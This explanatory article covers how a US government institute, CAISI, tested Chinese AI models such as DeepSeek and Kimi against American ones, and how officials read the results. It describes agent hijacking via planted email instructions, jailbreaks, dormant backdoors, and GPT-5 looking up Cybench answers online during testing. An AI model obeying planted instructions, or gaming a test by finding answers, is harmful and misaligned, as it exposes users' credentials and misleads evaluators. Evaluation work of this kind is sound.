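# How US government testers assess Chinese AI models, and what officials make of the results

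## The institute and its order to test Chinese models, 2023 to August 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the US Department of Commerce that tests artificial intelligence models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration turned it into CAISI in June 2025, and it was renamed again in autumn 2026. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In September 2025 it began publishing test results on the strongest models from the People's Republic of China (PRC). US officials had wanted tests like these for most of that year because they had no good way to tell how far China was behind.

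A minister usually learns of a new Chinese model from a press release in which the company claims to have matched the best American ones. If the claim is true, the limits on selling advanced chips to China may not be working, and hackers abroad may soon have tools that only American companies had before. A government that believes a false claim may panic and adopt bad policy. The company has a strong incentive to exaggerate. Its American competitors know more than most people, but they have products to sell and their own views on what Washington should do about China.

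In January 2025, after low-cost models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled Silicon Valley and Wall Street, the White House press secretary said that the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications, according to *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (Axios, 2025). Officials already had one estimate of the American lead, from a company judging its own position. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the company had told senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of the competition (The Washington Times, 2025).

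Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, complained to a House subcommittee in April that Washington's first reaction had rested entirely on DeepSeek's account of what its models could do. Fist, who worked on technology policy at a research organization called the Institute for Progress, thought DeepSeek was about eight months behind. He explained in a footnote that DeepSeek's V3 model scored roughly the same on benchmarks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic that had reportedly finished training some eight months before V3. Fist wanted independent figures, but he relied partly on a DeepSeek competitor, citing an essay by Anthropic's chief executive along with a public leaderboard.

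### What a test consists of

Testers evaluate a model by giving it tasks under controlled conditions and scoring the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, so every model faces the same ones. Testers also run a few well-known models, called reference models, on the same tasks for comparison, because a score of 45%, for example, means very little until one knows that last year's best model got 35%.

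Models learn from text, much of it from the internet, where published benchmarks also appear. A high score on a published benchmark may therefore show only that the model has seen the questions before. To avoid this, testers keep some benchmarks unpublished. A model can still learn the subject that one of these held-out benchmarks covers, but it can't memorize the answers.

Other tests examine how a model responds to people who want to misuse it. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, such as a request for an email that would trick a pensioner out of a bank password. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around the refusal. For example, the user might say the email is for a scene in a novel, and the chatbot then writes it.

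Agent hijacking doesn't need a malicious user at all. An agent is a model with access to software, so that it can read mail, run programs or buy things on someone's behalf. The attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. A woman asks her agent to summarize the morning's email, one of the messages contains an instruction to send her login details to a stranger, and the agent sends them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the results of such attacks in a simulated environment: hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency to which CAISI belongs.)

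### Open weights, and the models nobody can download

Whether a government can run these tests on a foreign model depends on how the developer distributes it. Training a model produces a very large collection of numbers, called its weights, and whoever has the weights has the model. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private. Their customers send questions to the company's computers and get answers back, which they can do only as long as the company allows it. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and its successor R1, so anyone can download these models, run them as often as they like, and modify them. Models released this way are called open-weight.

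CAISI can run a Chinese open-weight model on machines it chooses, without asking the developer. The developer can't cut off access or give government testers a better-behaved version than everyone else gets. The held-out questions also stay secret, because CAISI doesn't have to send them to a server in China. But without the developer's advice on which settings work best, CAISI may configure the model badly and score it below its real ability.

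Having a model's weights also doesn't let testers rule out a backdoor, which is behavior that stays dormant until a trigger sets it off. They can try many prompts without hitting the trigger. Fist told the subcommittee that there was no good way to detect backdoors, and cited Anthropic research in which models behaved normally until a condition was met, such as a certain date having passed.

CAISI's later comparisons, such as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, cover the most capable *publicly released* models of the two countries. American developers have agreed to give the government access before release, but Chinese developers have made no such offer. If a Chinese laboratory has a much better model on its own servers, a test of downloadable models will not find it. The comparisons also leave out the strongest internal American systems, so any "lag" they measure is between public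 releases. How closely that lag matches the gap between the laboratories themselves depends on how long each side holds its models back, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

### The AI Safety Institute, 2023 to early 2025

The unit began with quite different concerns. On a visit to Britain in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then vice president, announced the US AI Safety Institute, saying it would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use", MeriTalk reported. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was attending the British government's AI Safety Summit. NIST (2023) described the institute as part of its response to President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier.

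NIST was a natural place for the institute because it has spent more than 120 years on measurement and technical standards and isn't a regulator. In February 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced.

The institute could not force companies to hand over their models, so it needed their cooperation. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute also meant to give the companies feedback on safety, together with its British counterpart, UK AISI (then the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute). In November it set up and chaired a taskforce on national security testing. NIST's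 *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members including the Defense Department with its National Security Agency, the Energy Department with ten national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. It cites the fear that adversaries would misuse American AI and does not mention Chinese models.

The test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 gives the best picture of what the institute could do by then. American and British testers had the model for a limited period before its release. They asked it questions, which another model usually graded and a human then checked. They also set it up as an agent with software tools and let it work until it finished a task or ran out of steps, and they had scientists watch it at work. Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking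 tests. The reference models were two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main scores in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* were these:

| Tester and tasks | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level, from a set of 47 (15 public, 32 private) | 36% | 46% |
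| US: improving a machine-learning model, public tasks | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering, private tasks | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning, private tasks | 57% | 58% |

The first two rows both measure hacking skill but give opposite results, which matters to anyone who plans to rank countries this way. In the American test o1 beat the best reference model by ten points, and in the British test it lost by ten. This may be because the American challenges were all public and most of the British ones were not, but the British figure also covers only one level of difficulty, so it's hard to say.

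The test was also small, with only 40 challenges, of which o1 solved 18 (45%) and the next-best model solved 14 (35%). NIST reported that o1 solved every challenge that any reference model had solved, so the two models differed on exactly four challenges, all solved by o1. If two equally good models differed on four challenges, one of them would solve all four about one time in eight (2 × ½⁴). The result is therefore suggestive at best, and NIST warned that smaller differences might lie within the margin of error.

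The testers also faced a practical difficulty, because the version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but still cautioned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher. A score depends on both the model and the software around it. The testers had this trouble with the software even though o1's American developer was cooperating, and with a Chinese model they have to get it right without the developer's help.

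### DeepSeek before the renaming

Then the institute nearly disappeared. When President Trump returned to office, he rescinded Biden's executive order, which removed the institute's original mandate but did not abolish the institute. In February 2025, the administration was reported to be about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and Fortune (2025) concluded, wrongly, that the institute was "effectively done for". These reports came in the same weeks that officials most wanted to know what DeepSeek's models could do.

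The institute seems to have published nothing on the subject. Between the o1 test and the summer of 2025, NIST's list of the unit's publications has only a second draft of some guidelines and an item on AI agents. The first item about DeepSeek dates from September 2025. The list can't rule out internal or classified work, and the institute did chair a taskforce that included the National Security Agency. But Fist's April testimony suggests that, as far as an outside specialist could tell, no dedicated government team was already working on DeepSeek. Fist asked for one that could give policymakers fast analysis of foreign models "before they become headline events", and suggested that NIST might set up or adapt such a team, for instance within the AI Safety Institute.

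Fist's list of duties for that team went beyond what the institute had been doing. The team would predict the abilities of unreleased foreign models from research papers, code and indirect signals, and draw on the intelligence agencies and the big American developers. It would also help write the technical thresholds in export controls.

Some members of Congress wanted to keep the institute for such reasons. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, raised it with Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, at the confirmation hearing on January 29. After calling DeepSeek's model "TikTok on steroids", Curtis offered to help if the institute needed "a new life or new legs", according to a transcript from his office. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, asked Lutnick in writing whether he would support NIST's work on testing for AI reliability and safety. He answered, in the Senate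 Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), that NIST should ensure American leadership on AI standards, and promised to work with senators on a bill to authorize the institute. His reply did not include the word "safety", which was dropped from the institute's name about four months later.

### June 2025: the institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He said the new center would evaluate and enhance American innovation while ensuring that commercial systems "remain secure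 to our national security standards".

In an opinion piece published the next day, Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since he was both freeing companies from national security standards and holding them to such standards. Carvao thought the commitment to standards had survived but the emphasis had moved from safety to *secure* innovation.

Others were less bothered. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as the same core mission under a new name. CIO Dive found that technology trade associations favored the change and that it drew little attention compared with the fight over a ban on state AI laws. The Commerce Department's press office did not immediately answer CIO Dive's question about what was different. The more practical worry was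 that the White House had proposed cuts to NIST's budget and important staff were leaving.

The clearest answer to CIO Dive's question is in the list of six tasks that came with the announcement. Some of the tasks were not new. CAISI would keep making voluntary agreements with developers, developing guidelines with the rest of NIST, coordinating with the military and the intelligence agencies, and testing for what the department called "demonstrable risks", namely cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the following May.

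But two of the tasks had no real precedent in the institute's published work. The first was to lead assessments of what US and "adversary" AI systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI. The second was to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. The remaining task was to represent American interests abroad against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome, and to secure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

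These tasks call for different kinds of evidence. Benchmarks measure capability. Counts of downloads and users measure adoption, but a model can be popular because it is free and good enough, whether or not it is the best. A search for backdoors may find none without proving that none exist. "The state of international competition" is vaguer, and somebody has to decide which measurements go into it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit's page under its latest name, still lists nearly the same six tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

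### The Action Plan

Seven weeks later, the White House instructed CAISI to test Chinese models in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has three relevant passages (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

The best-known passage is in a section on free speech. CAISI is to conduct research and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of frontier models (the most capable available at the time) from the PRC "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The second passage, in a section on national security, repeats the June task list almost word for word: backdoors and foreign influence, the capabilities of US and adversary systems, adoption, and the state of competition. In the third, the White House asks the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and others to collect and share intelligence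 on foreign frontier AI projects. This intelligence would cover unreleased models and would presumably stay secret.

Only the first passage mentions publishing, and it concerns evaluations for propaganda and censorship. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, also read it as an instruction to check Chinese models against Communist Party directives. The task of measuring how capable the models are is in the second passage, which doesn't mention publication. NIST's September 2025 release described the plan less precisely, as directing CAISI to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC", omitting both the censorship part and the words "as appropriate". The plan therefore never required anyone to publish the figures that later attracted the most attention, on how far China is behind.

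The AI Action Plan was also a set of "recommended policy actions", not a law. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the section on national security evaluations but noted that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did with it.

The national security section does contain a good reason for officials to want to know the lag in months, even if they don't care who is winning. According to that section, because America leads, the dangers in American frontier models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. If that's right, the lag is a warning period. Suppose an American model can suddenly break into power company networks, and Chinese open-weight models are eight months behind. Power companies then have about eight months to fix their systems before anyone in the world can download the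 same ability. If the lag is three months, they have to make the same repairs much faster.

Seven Republican senators, including Curtis, were more interested in spying. On August 1, 2025, they wrote to Lutnick about backdoors and other vulnerabilities in Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's R1. They noted that Congress had already had to pay billions to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from American telephone networks, and they didn't want to do the same with AI. They asked how Lutnick planned to use CAISI to investigate, whether Americans' data was reaching the Chinese military, and whether Chinese developers had obtained restricted chips or broken the terms of use of American models. They also asked for a briefing as soon as practical.

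Benchmarks can test little of that. Data reaches servers in China through DeepSeek's own app and website, and a company doesn't send DeepSeek anything merely by running the downloaded weights on its own computers. Finding out where the chips came from is a job for investigators. CAISI could directly test only one part of the letter, which was how the models behave when someone builds an application on them.

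### A tester inside a department of trade

All of this work is done within the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American companies sell their products. In its June announcement, the department made CAISI the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The Action Plan then assigned Commerce to gather industry proposals for complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to export to allies. The department later authorized sales of advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, saying this would promote "American AI dominance". It also runs the export controls meant to keep such chips out of China.

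A finding that Chinese models are far behind is therefore useful to the department, because it can be used to sell American AI abroad and suggests that the export controls are working. But a finding that China is close would also help anyone in the department who wanted stricter controls or a larger budget. The department has a conflict of interest, but readers can't tell from that which way to correct the results. NIST's habits offer some protection. In the o1 report, the testers named their reference models, gave both favorable and unfavorable scores, and listed the problems they'd had. A reader who distrusts the department can check at least the public part of such work.

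The institute has less protection in law. In March 2025, Brookings had called for a technical agency with nonpartisan experts, adequate funding and permanent authorization from Congress. The institute had no such authorization. It existed because a president had wanted it, so the next administration could change its name and tasks with a press release.

Lutnick, the man in charge, sounded as if he had already made up his mind about DeepSeek. When Curtis said at the January hearing that he was skeptical the Chinese had built something cheaper and better, Lutnick replied, "Well, it's easy to be cheaper if you steal it." CAISI published its first test of a Chinese model eight months later.

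## September to December 2025: the first tests, of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, ten weeks after the Action Plan. It found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, but that their use around the world was rising fast. These findings gave some support both to Lutnick, who took them as proof of American dominance, and to Axios, which ran the headline *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

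### Seven models and 19 benchmarks

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1, which had unsettled Wall Street in January; R1-0528, an update from May; and V3.1, which had come out in August and was the strongest of the three. It compared them with four American models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 were among the most capable models then on sale, and GPT-5-mini was a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was the only American model in the test that anyone could download.

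Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance, and the rest presumably covered security and censorship. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. It had to write its own censorship test because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware. The site also noted that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2, that same week, so the "best DeepSeek model" in the evaluation was already out of date when Lutnick announced the results.

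*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights on local machines rather than through the developers' own services. That can be true only of DeepSeek and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI therefore tested DeepSeek's models without any filters that DeepSeek might add in its app, but could reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 only through services that their developers control. This difference could affect safety scores considerably, though it has little effect on mathematics scores.

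### How far behind DeepSeek was

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, NIST reported, and the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model "solves over 20% more tasks". Many readers will have taken this to mean 20 percentage points, but it is a ratio. One can work this out from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, which lists scores for most of the September models alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer Chinese model. All figures are percentages of tasks solved:

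| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
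| MMMLU (general knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

In SWE-Bench Verified, a model gets real bug reports from software projects and must repair the code. Opus 4 solved 66.7% of these tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a difference of 12 percentage points, which means Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40.0%, so GPT-5 solved 84% more. "Over 20%" is therefore the bottom of a range, which Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives as 20% to 80%. The phrase makes the software gap sound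 bigger than it was to readers who think in percentage points, and it makes the hacking gap sound much smaller than it was.

There was hardly any gap in general knowledge. V3.1 was about one point behind the best American model on MMLU-Pro, and even R1, by then eight months old, was less than three points behind. Nearly every model scores close to 90% on this test, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

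The "best American model" also changes from row to row. Opus 4 led in software engineering and GPT-5 led in most other subjects, so CAISI was comparing V3.1 with different American models depending on the subject. That is a sensible way to measure what a country can do, but nobody can buy a single model with all of those top scores, and each American model did less well on its own. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks in the table (once by only half a point) and gpt-oss on six. MeriTalk left out this detail when it reported that three DeepSeek models "fell behind four American AI models" on almost every benchmark.

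The sharpest published criticism came from Hartford, a developer of modified open models, some with their safeguards removed. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" and complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI had compared it with gpt-oss, which is open. Hartford could fairly have complained that this was the only open American model included, with no Llama from Meta. MeriTalk noticed that Elon Musk's Grok was missing too. DeepSeek looks best in the comparison Hartford asked for. In the autumn of 2025, a company that wanted a model to download and run itself would have done better with V3.1 than with gpt-oss on most tasks other than hacking. NIST did not include this among its key findings.

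Hartford also objected to the private benchmarks, which outsiders can't reproduce. But the eight benchmarks in the table are public, so anyone with enough computing power can check the results, and V3.1 trails on all eight. However, models can sometimes find the answers to public tests online. CAISI staff read transcripts of models attempting Cybench and found three cases in which GPT-5 had done this and none in which R1 or R1-0528 had, NIST reported. If all three cases counted toward GPT-5's published score and it tried each challenge only once, removing them would lower its score by 7.5 points, leaving it 26 points ahead of V3.1.

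It's harder to know whether CAISI set up every model equally well. Daily Security Review reports that developers' own scores tended to be higher than those of outside testers, above all in software engineering. CAISI's staff attributed such differences to the software around the model, the limit on how much text it may produce, and chance. A setup distorts a comparison only if it holds some models back more than others. For example, one that happens to suit GPT-5 would make DeepSeek look worse than it is.

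In the seven months between R1 and V3.1, DeepSeek's score rose from 25.4% to 54.8% in software engineering and from 16.7% to 40.0% on Cybench. American models were improving too, so these gains alone do not show that the gap was closing. NIST's summary did not give DeepSeek's lag in months, but an earlier test allows an estimate. In the o1 test of December 2024, on what seems to be the same set of 40 hacking challenges, o1 scored 45% and the next-best model 35%. V3.1, from August 2025, scored 40%, which would put DeepSeek about eight months behind in hacking. This estimate is rough, as the testers may well have changed their methods between the two tests.

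### The cost of a finished task

DeepSeek had become famous for being cheap, so the cost finding was the most surprising. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios identified the model as GPT-5-mini.

This is compatible with DeepSeek's low prices. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and models vary widely in how many tokens they use on a task. If one model costs $1 per million tokens and needs three million to fix a bug, while another costs $2 per million and needs one million, the job costs $3 with the first model and $2 with the second. CAISI compared the cost of whole tasks. According to Ticong, this included retries and the use of software tools, and much of DeepSeek's price advantage disappeared.

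Hartford wrote that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" and that CAISI had given no method. But the finding was about cost per task, and CAISI did explain some of its method. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI gave reasons for pairing V3.1 with a smaller American model of about the same ability and admitted that the pairing was imperfect. CAISI also included an appendix defining how it weighted tokens, and NIST was still referring readers to that appendix in 2026.

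A better objection is that the 35% comes from a single pair of models, while NIST's heading above it was about "DeepSeek models" and "comparable U.S. models" in general. Some users who might want V3.1 also can't use GPT-5-mini. A hospital that can't let patient records leave the building, for example, needs a model it can run on its own computers, and what it pays depends on its hardware and electricity. Prices also change quickly. In May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

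Ticong also reports that DeepSeek took 1.7 seconds on average to respond, compared with 1.2 for the leading American models, and could process only 64,000 tokens at once, so long tasks needed extra passes. The response time, at least, must depend partly on the hardware, and anyone who downloads the weights can choose faster hardware.

### Hijacked agents

The security results were much more lopsided. To test agent hijacking, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. An earlier NIST study describes its four simulated settings (an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank), each with software tools the agent can use. In each trial, the testers check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

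Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the attacker's instructions 12 times as often as those built on the American frontier models. The DeepSeek models' failure rates were also high in absolute terms. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-step login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review. A business that let V3.1 read its email and act on it in 2025 was taking a serious risk. CAISI cited the result again in 2026, when NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models remained more vulnerable than leading American ones.

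The number 12 partly reflects the choice of American models, since Anthropic and OpenAI had worked on this problem more than most developers. In a later set of hijacking tests with different scenarios, attackers succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against V3.1 and 2.0% against GPT-5, but in 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If CAISI had included a Google model among its references, the difference between the countries might have looked much smaller. Later Chinese models didn't all have the weakness, as publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested in 2026.

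### Jailbreaks and missing filters

For the jailbreak test, CAISI gave the models plainly malicious requests, reworded with a common, publicly known technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American reference models with 8%. Ticong gives similar compliance rates for requests about phishing, malware and the like, with 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models.

The 94% and the 8% may not measure quite the same thing. A company that offers a chatbot online can add one program to catch dangerous questions and another to catch dangerous answers. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights without any such filters, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have had them running on their models. A customer using DeepSeek's own app might have met more refusals.

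But an attacker would also choose CAISI's setup, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without DeepSeek's filters. And if CAISI included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, in this test, then gpt-oss complied with at most 12% of requests, so missing filters can't explain most of the difference. Hartford called gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though, and a more determined attacker might have had an easier time with it than CAISI did, because CAISI used a common technique, which the model's developers would have trained it to resist first.

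A high refusal rate also gives limited protection against criminals when a model is open-weight. As NIST acknowledged in its later assessment of GLM-5.2, people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if it resists jailbreaks well. The 94% figure is therefore most useful to a company that wants to offer DeepSeek to its customers and doesn't want it to give instructions for crimes.

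Hartford attributed the result to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training. That's plausible, and it would mean that we can't infer much from a model's safeguards about how advanced its developer is. The Chinese company Huawei and Zhejiang University soon produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei said blocked nearly all common threats, as Ticong reported. This is some evidence for Hartford's explanation, because if another company could add the safeguards later, DeepSeek probably could have added them too.

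### Communist Party narratives

The Action Plan had specifically asked for one evaluation, of how far Chinese models agree with Communist Party talking points. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. A model's score is the average percentage of the Party's talking points that its answers agree with.

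NIST reported in its summary that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American ones. The rates were low, however. According to Ticong, V3.1 echoed 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. The fourfold difference therefore fits the answers in Chinese, while the difference in English was closer to double. By this measure, V3.1 would usually have answered a question in English about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan without repeating the Party's version.

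Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, asked five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, about false claims promoted by Beijing. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. This rate is much higher than CAISI's 5 and 12%, but the results are compatible because the methods differed. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news, built its questions around known falsehoods and counted any failure to provide accurate information, while CAISI averaged over long lists of talking points. NewsGuard also seems to have tested the public versions of the chatbots, which may have additional filters.

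The researchers agree on the direction of the effect. Euronews (2026) reported on a study in *PNAS Nexus* that put more than 100 political questions to Chinese and foreign chatbots. The Chinese chatbots more often refused to answer or answered inaccurately, including on questions about Taiwan, ethnic minorities and democracy activists.

The cause of the slant is less clear. The DeepSeek weights ran on American machines, where no censor in Beijing could remove an answer, so the slant had to be in the model itself. The developer may train a model to avoid certain subjects, as Chinese law encourages, or the model may pick up the slant from its training data. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media gets into training data and can influence answers about China. The American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus were also affected, giving answers friendlier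 to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A higher score in Chinese is therefore poor evidence of deliberate censorship unless an American model is asked the same questions in the same language. CAISI had American models to compare with, and DeepSeek still scored higher.

Hartford complained that CAISI hadn't tested American models for American bias. The reason was that the Action Plan asked only about Chinese bias. In AGORA's copy of the plan, the White House also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation from its general guidance on AI risk. Two months later, CAISI, which is part of NIST, was counting misleading statements about China. That doesn't make the count wrong, but the White House had decided in advance to look only for Chinese propaganda.

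### More downloads, by several measures

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000%, or roughly elevenfold, since January 2025. R1 came out that month, so the starting point was low, and almost any popular new product would show a large percentage increase. Downloads are also an imprecise measure of use, because a single download may represent a student who tries the model once or a company that serves a million customers with it.

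Other measures also suggested growing use. Ticong reports that V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' questions to many models. This was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison had handled in its first month. Daily Security Review reports that, by some counts, modified versions of Chinese models on public sites outnumbered those of models from the major American providers combined.

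All of this is in some tension with the claim that DeepSeek lagged in adoption, though they can both be true if DeepSeek grew quickly from a small base while far more people used ChatGPT. Someone deciding whether to worry needs to know whether the growth or the gap matters more, which can't be determined from a download count.

### Lutnick's reading of the results

In the statement NIST published with the findings, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is a fair description of how DeepSeek compared with GPT-5 and Opus 4 in the subjects where they did best, such as hacking. In general knowledge, though, DeepSeek was about a point behind, and it beat the one American model that people could download on most of the benchmarks in the table.

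Lutnick went on to say that the weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, but no other foreign models, such as those of the French company Mistral. Being foreign doesn't make a model easy to hijack. The hijacking results do support a narrower warning, that a business shouldn't let DeepSeek's 2025 models act on email from strangers without extra protection. The broader warning was more useful for selling American AI to foreign governments, which was part of Lutnick's job.

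The word "dangerous" also suggested spying. Hartford described a panic online, with claims that DeepSeek's weights were compromised or that China was watching through them, and replied correctly that CAISI had shown neither. In CAISI's simulations, a hijacked agent gave passwords to whoever had planted the instruction, who could be anyone, with or without ties to China. Hartford accused NIST of deliberately confusing DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with the downloaded weights, which don't. That accusation goes too far for NIST's summary, where the risks are about security flaws and censored answers. But Hartford was also too confident that the weights were safe, since running them and watching for network traffic can't rule out a dormant backdoor in the model's behavior.

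People in Washington mostly found support for what they already thought. One reaction in Axios was that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models. A week after its release, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, discussed it in a policy brief together with export controls on chips. FDD stressed that DeepSeek still relied on American hardware and recounted allegations, which it called unproven, that the company had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. CAISI's benchmarks have no bearing on those allegations, because how a company obtained its chips doesn't affect its model's scores.

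### Kimi K2 Thinking

The next Chinese model CAISI tested was Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that another company, Moonshot AI, released on November 6, 2025. CAISI published its results on December 12 on a single web page, without a statement from Lutnick. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, ahead of DeepSeek's but behind the leading American models.

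CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That's about right on average, since Kimi gained around four points per benchmark in the table above. But it's odd to single out those two subjects, because Kimi gained the most in them. It rose by 14 points on CVE-Bench, closing nearly half of V3.1's distance to the best American model, though it gained nothing on Cybench. It rose by about seven points on each mathematics contest, and on one of them, SMT 2025, it beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8%.

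The analytics company Artificial Analysis was far more impressed, ranking Kimi second in the world, just behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). Both verdicts might come from honest testing. Kimi was close to GPT-5 in science and mathematics, so a ranking that gives those subjects a lot of weight will place it near the top. CAISI gave more attention to hacking and software engineering, where Kimi trailed GPT-5 by 7 to 34 points. A minister who read only Artificial Analysis's ranking would have concluded that China had practically caught up, while CAISI's results alone would have suggested that little had changed since September.

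CAISI's comparison also slightly favored Kimi. CAISI reused GPT-5 and Opus 4 from the September evaluation and described them as "older models". American developers had released newer ones by December, so Kimi was probably further behind the frontier than the table shows. But it beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks, and CAISI acknowledged that Kimi had advanced the open-weight frontier.

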